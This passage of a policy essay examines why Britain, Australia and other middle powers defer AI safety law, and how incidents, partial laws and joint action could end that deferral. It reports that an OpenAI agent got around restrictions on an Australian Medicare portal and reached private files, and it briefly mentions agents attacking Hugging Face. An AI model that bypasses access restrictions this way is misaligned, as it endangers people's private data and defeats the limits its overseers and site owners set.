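By this measure Britain is a contributor, even though it has no AI safety law. Its contribution is less secure than it would be under a law, because AISI can access unreleased models only if their developers agree. It also doesn't cover the other classes of good. For example, nobody would learn from AISI's test results in London, however good, about an incident in Manchester that the developer kept quiet. Australia and Canada have set up institutes too, but their governments can't claim credit for AISI's results.

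### Can a powerless country free-ride?

The charge of free-riding implies that a country ought to contribute, which seems unfair if its contribution would change nothing. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) found that the meaning of the charge remained very much in doubt even when applied to America's military allies. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, describes large groups whose members benefit whether or not they take part, but in which no member can secure the benefit alone. He treats individual powerlessness as a normal part of the problem, so it can't completely excuse a country for not contributing.

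If the large country in the example has already made the safeguard, a small country that spends 3 on a duplicate adds nothing, and it wrongs nobody by saving its money. It is still free-riding, but the remedy would be to help pay for the existing safeguard rather than build a second one.

If the safeguard instead costs 5, and is still worth 4 to the large country and 1 to each of the other four, the large country won't act alone. If the small countries contribute 0.5 each, the large one pays the remaining 3 and comes out 1 ahead, while each small one comes out 0.5 ahead. One small country can then drop out without changing the outcome, because the large one can cover the missing share and still come out 0.5 ahead. If three drop out, the large country would lose 0.5 by covering their shares, so nobody gets the safeguard. Each of the three could have correctly said that its own share would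 make no difference as long as the others paid.

A middle power's decision about AI is closer to this second case wherever protection is still missing, as with combined incident data. A middle power may also have more influence than it admits. Simmons and Elkins found in their study of capital controls that governments follow their peers, and developers would have reason to fear the precedent of a British law only if other countries might copy it. A government that says other countries would copy its law can't also claim that it has no effect on the outcome.

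Apart from the Swiss explanation, there is little evidence that governments have deferred legislation because foreign safeguards already protect them. British, Canadian and Australian ministers have talked about investment, access to models and the adequacy of existing law. They probably wouldn't say publicly that they were relying on California, so their silence doesn't rule out that motive. But a government that defers because it fears losing a data centre gets the same free protection as one that planned to rely on foreign law, and that protection makes its decision easier to accept.

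## How deferral ends, through incidents, partial laws and joint action

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Foreign safeguards had not prevented it, and no Australian law clearly required the company to report it. By November the Australian government was promising binding duties for every frontier developer in its market, without waiting for Washington to pass a law first. It had dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails a year earlier.

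### The Medicare breach and Australia's reversal

The OpenAI agent, running on a prototype model still in training, got around restrictions on a health statistics portal and reached a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a generic email address that officials check once a day. The company says it learned of the breach only in August, and that the breach was unintentional and exposed no private information. It was one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026).

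OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach, and some weeks more to tell anyone in Canberra. A duty to report incidents would have shortened only the second delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't detected.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new safety regulator. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage major risks, report incidents, allow independent assessment, publish their safety frameworks and adapt as the standards change. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to ABC News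 (2026) in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator*.

Almost none of this is law yet.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Six duties for frontier AI companies | Announced, for a bill expected in early 2027 |
| A regulator to enforce them | Announced, not yet created |
| Penalties | Promised, with no amounts |
| Model checks by the AI Safety Institute | The institute exists, but the checks are not yet compulsory |
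| A crime of failing to prevent harm by one's own model | Under consideration |
| Privacy policies that disclose automated decisions | Enacted, in force from 10 December |

The possible new crime comes from the review. A company would commit it if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* quotes two legal academics who were cautious. Michael Duffy expects fault and foreseeability to be hard to prove. Ed Santow thinks civil penalties would be more useful, as in workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard can bring criminal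 charges.

### What the breach changed

In July, before anyone in Australia's government knew of the breach, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised in *AI in Australia's interests* to legislate national standards early in 2027. The standards were mostly about data centres, which would have to underwrite their own power supply and use water efficiently. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* traces them to expectations the government had announced in March. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), a consultation paper in September added safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting.

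Conditions on training would have done little about the Medicare breach, because Australia's copyright rules have so far discouraged companies from training such models there. The November duties are much wider, because they would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models.

The reversal is incomplete because the November plan is about frontier developers and doesn't restore the duties that the dropped guardrails would have placed on companies that only use AI in high-risk settings. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that ministers abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation.

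The EU and California already impose duties similar to those Australia is proposing, so Albanese exaggerated somewhat when he called Australia "a first mover". Australia's drafters can borrow from both texts, and developers already do much of what the duties would require. The compulsory independent checks and new crime would go further, and if developers resist, it will probably be over these.

No developer appears to have threatened to leave Australia. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation, according to So. The companies have complained mainly about copyright. Computer Weekly reported in July that Anthropic had linked its planned Australian investments to clarity on copyright and its legal obligations. The lack of threats is encouraging for a government that fears losing access to models, but companies have not yet seen a bill or the size of the fines.

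OpenAI and Anthropic also want data centres in Australia. OpenAI's partner NextDC plans a 612-megawatt centre in Sydney, and Anthropic's partner plans a 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland. Both were awaiting government approval when the news of the breach came out, and a company waiting for approval has reason to stay polite. The government, for its part, has kept competing for investment since it stopped deferring. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the September consultation paper from the prime minister's department, says that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment".

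The American reaction is harder to predict. The US government had already objected to Australia's social media ban and called Australia's user safety plans "censorship". Fraser told Reuters in September that Australian ministers either didn't expect a backlash or had decided that public concern at home mattered more.

### Why a minor breach could move a government

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments act when a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined how "focusing events" help bring this about. These events are sudden and fairly rare, they affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. They must either do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, so a breach with minor effects can qualify. Birkland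 compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended a good deal on whether organised groups were ready to press for a new policy.

The US Congress has several times passed stalled legislation after a disaster. A bill to reform drug regulation had been stuck since 1933 when, in the autumn of 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The following June, Congress passed a law that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had also failed for over a decade to agree on liability for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

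In both cases, the bills or much of the work on them predated the disaster. Australian officials were also already preparing legislation on AI standards and could add safety duties to it. Britain had promised an AI bill but never published one. British voters also had less cause to demand a response when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, because the victim was a foreign company.

These examples can make disasters seem more likely to produce laws than they are, because people remember the disasters that did. The explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a much larger spill than the *Exxon Valdez*, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety. Regulators tightened their own rules, and a later administration loosened some of them in 2019.

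A law passed in response to an incident also tends to focus on that kind of incident. Australia's plan gives a lot of attention to hacking and prompt reporting. Its duty to manage "major risks" could cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but nobody knows yet how the bill will define the term. If the first serious incident kills thousands of people, a government that waited for it will have acted too late to prevent those deaths.

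### Britain's partial law

A government can also address one kind of AI harm in a bill on another subject. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. On 19 October 2026, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

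Smith, who opposes the clause, writes that it would let the government inspect developers, test their systems and require them to test their models themselves. Ministers could impose sanctions on developers that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier, and so come under the clause, if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model, even if the developer has no office in Britain.

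On 24 November the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill, one of the last steps before it becomes law. Four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as proposed legislation. The government says secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow. The details will depend on that legislation, so companies can't yet know which tests they would have to run.

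On Smith's account, the clause would partly fill two of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified: the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' claims. It would do so only for cyber security, and would not obviously help with a model that gives advice on pathogens or with protecting whistleblowers.

By adding the powers to an existing bill, the government avoided having to find parliamentary time for a new one. Smith objects that it also avoided scrutiny, since ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments and left about a day to debate it. The complaint is fair because the powers are so broad.

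She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11%. Smith uses these figures to argue that regulation is already reducing Britain's access. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must reflect other laws or commercial choices. The EU's share was four percentage points higher, with the AI Act and several other digital laws in place. These percentages don't distinguish a delay of a week from one of a year, or a minor model from the best one available. Still, they suggest a much smaller effect than the loss of access that Jonathan Reynolds gave as a reason for having no general AI law.

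Reynolds's warning came seven weeks after his government proposed compulsory tests, which developers would presumably dislike more than most duties. Ministers may think a clause in a cyber security bill sets less of a precedent. Other countries looking for an AI law to copy might not notice it, and developers could accept it without appearing to accept AI regulation in general.

A week before the amendment, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had defended a mixture of laws and expertise. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed for lack of enforcement. It is a good example, but it also supports his critics. Parliament gave those inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent,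 which the AI Security Institute lacks despite having over a hundred technical experts.

### Four markets and one rule

Australia and Britain are each acting alone, so a developer can treat each as a small market it could do without. In the earlier example, a developer left a country where it earned 100 because the testing duty would have cost it 110, with 20 from compliance and 90 from the precedent. Suppose four countries of the same size adopt one rule, and the developer has to accept it in all four or sell in none. Leaving would then cost it 400, while staying would still cost 110, so it stays.

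| Countries with the rule | Profit at stake | Cost if the countries share one test and one precedent | Cost if each country adds 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 220 |
| 3 | 300 | 110 | 330 |
| 4 | 400 | 110 | 440 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. If every country's law costs the developer as much as the first one did, four countries are no better off than one, and the developer leaves them all. Joint action helps only to the extent that the developer's costs grow more slowly than its profits as more countries join.

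Governments can limit the cost of compliance by accepting the same tests. Even with four separate sets of tests, compliance and one precedent would cost the developer 80 + 90 = 170, well below the 400 that the four markets are worth to it. Governments have less control over the precedent, because a rule shared by four countries would probably persuade more of the others than a British law would. In the earlier example, the duty would cost the developer 900 if it spread to its other markets. If shared tests kept compliance at 20, the developer would leave the four countries only if staying made that spread more than 42 percentage points more likely (380 ÷ 900). The threshold for one country is about nine points (80 ÷ 900).

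A developer might withhold only its newest model, which earned 30 of the 100 in each country. Four countries would then put 120 at stake, just above the cost of 110, but three would put only 90 at stake. Preventing this partial withdrawal therefore takes all four countries, although two are enough to prevent a complete exit.

The calculation also assumes that all four countries keep the rule. A developer could offer one of them a data centre in return for dropping it, and would make the offer to whichever government was least committed. The four markets also differ in size. Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea together have an economy about half the size of the EU's, and Britain accounts for about 40% of that combined economy, so a British withdrawal would hurt most. Finally, the calculation leaves out the American government, which could forbid a developer to submit its models for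 foreign tests however much profit was at stake.

### What the coalition proposals bind anyone to do

In his Davos speech, Mark Carney proposed that middle powers form different coalitions for different issues. On AI, he spoke of working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. This approach fits the four-market calculation, which requires a few committed countries rather than a world treaty. But Carney named no rule that members would adopt and no penalty for leaving, and his speech did not bind any country, including Canada.

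In October 2026 Chatham House, the London think tank, argued for Britain as a coordinator. Britain is a plausible choice because it has the best-known testing institute among the middle powers. But the proposal creates no obligations, and Britain would find the job easier if it had a frontier law to offer as a model. It can at least share what it learns, though Telecompaper reports that the government intends to limit information sharing abroad under its cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would include two of the main deferring countries but leave out Japan and South Korea.

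Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Narayan said AI will be a central focus. He wants the AI Security Institute to help shape a common understanding of technical standards. The Commons committee is more ambitious and has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security that year.

A convention binds the states that ratify it, while a G20 declaration binds no one. The G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, most other members issued a declaration without it, so a US refusal need not stop them from agreeing on a text. A treaty within the year looks optimistic, since the Council of Europe needed about two years to negotiate its convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024.

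The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has the most signatures so far. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer that decides testing isn't appropriate can skip it without breaking its promise. The promise to share alerts is more useful because it addresses what went wrong in Australia, but it would give no legal remedy to a government that heard nothing for three months.

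### Laws that make it safer to go first

A parliament can pass a law that takes effect only when enough other places have passed one like it. American states did this with an agreement that lets nurses work across state lines. The revised version was to take effect once 26 states had enacted it, or at the end of 2018 if that came sooner. The 26th state enacted it in July 2017. Middle powers could do the same with a law on AI testing. In the example above, a threshold of two countries would be enough to stop a developer from leaving altogether.

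Such a law may also never start. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, but it would take effect only once four other states, including a neighbour, had similar laws and the north-eastern states among them had a combined population of more than 20 million. Those conditions were never met. Vermont, with about 625,000 people, passed its own law in 2014 without any such condition. When that law took effect in July 2016, several large food companies, including General Mills, began labelling nationwide. Congress replaced it with a looser national rule within the month. Vermont's experience supports both sides of the argument over deferral, because a small market changed what companies did nationwide and a larger jurisdiction then overrode its law. The US government couldn't repeal a Canadian or Australian statute, though it has other ways to apply pressure.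 The fixed date in the nurses' agreement is probably the better design, because it prevents governments from using each other's delay as a reason to wait indefinitely.

Countries can also share testing. The OECD's mutual acceptance of chemical data is one precedent, and drug approval is a closer one. Regulators in Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide up the assessment of a new drug, and each then decides for itself whether to approve it. For AI, Britain could test a model for cyber risks while Canada examined another danger, and the developer would submit one file. This would keep compliance costs in the four-market example close to 20 instead of 80.

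The arrangement for medicines works because companies can't sell a new drug in any of the five countries without approval. Unless the law requires testing, an AI developer has no need to submit a file, however convenient the procedure. A country that relies on a partner's tests also risks losing evidence whenever the partner does. If Australia and Canada had depended on British tests in September 2026, the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic could have deprived all three countries of evidence at once.

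A third design gives ministers a power now and lets them decide later whether to use it. Britain did this with plain packaging for cigarettes. Australia introduced plain packaging in December 2012, and in July 2013 the British government postponed its own plan to see the results. In 2014 Parliament nevertheless gave ministers the power to make the rules. They used it the following year, and the rules took effect in May 2016. Britain therefore waited for evidence from another middle power without needing a new bill to act on it.

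The AI clause in the cyber security bill would similarly give ministers a reserve power. Such a power may influence companies before anyone uses it, as Australia's threat to apply its news payments law to Facebook did. But ministers can also choose never to use it. In 2017 Parliament passed a law requiring pornography sites to check their users' ages, and in 2019, after repeated delays, the government announced that it would not bring that part of the law into force. A developer will take a reserve power seriously only if it thinks ministers might use it, and British ministers have spent much of 2026 explaining why they would rather not use it.
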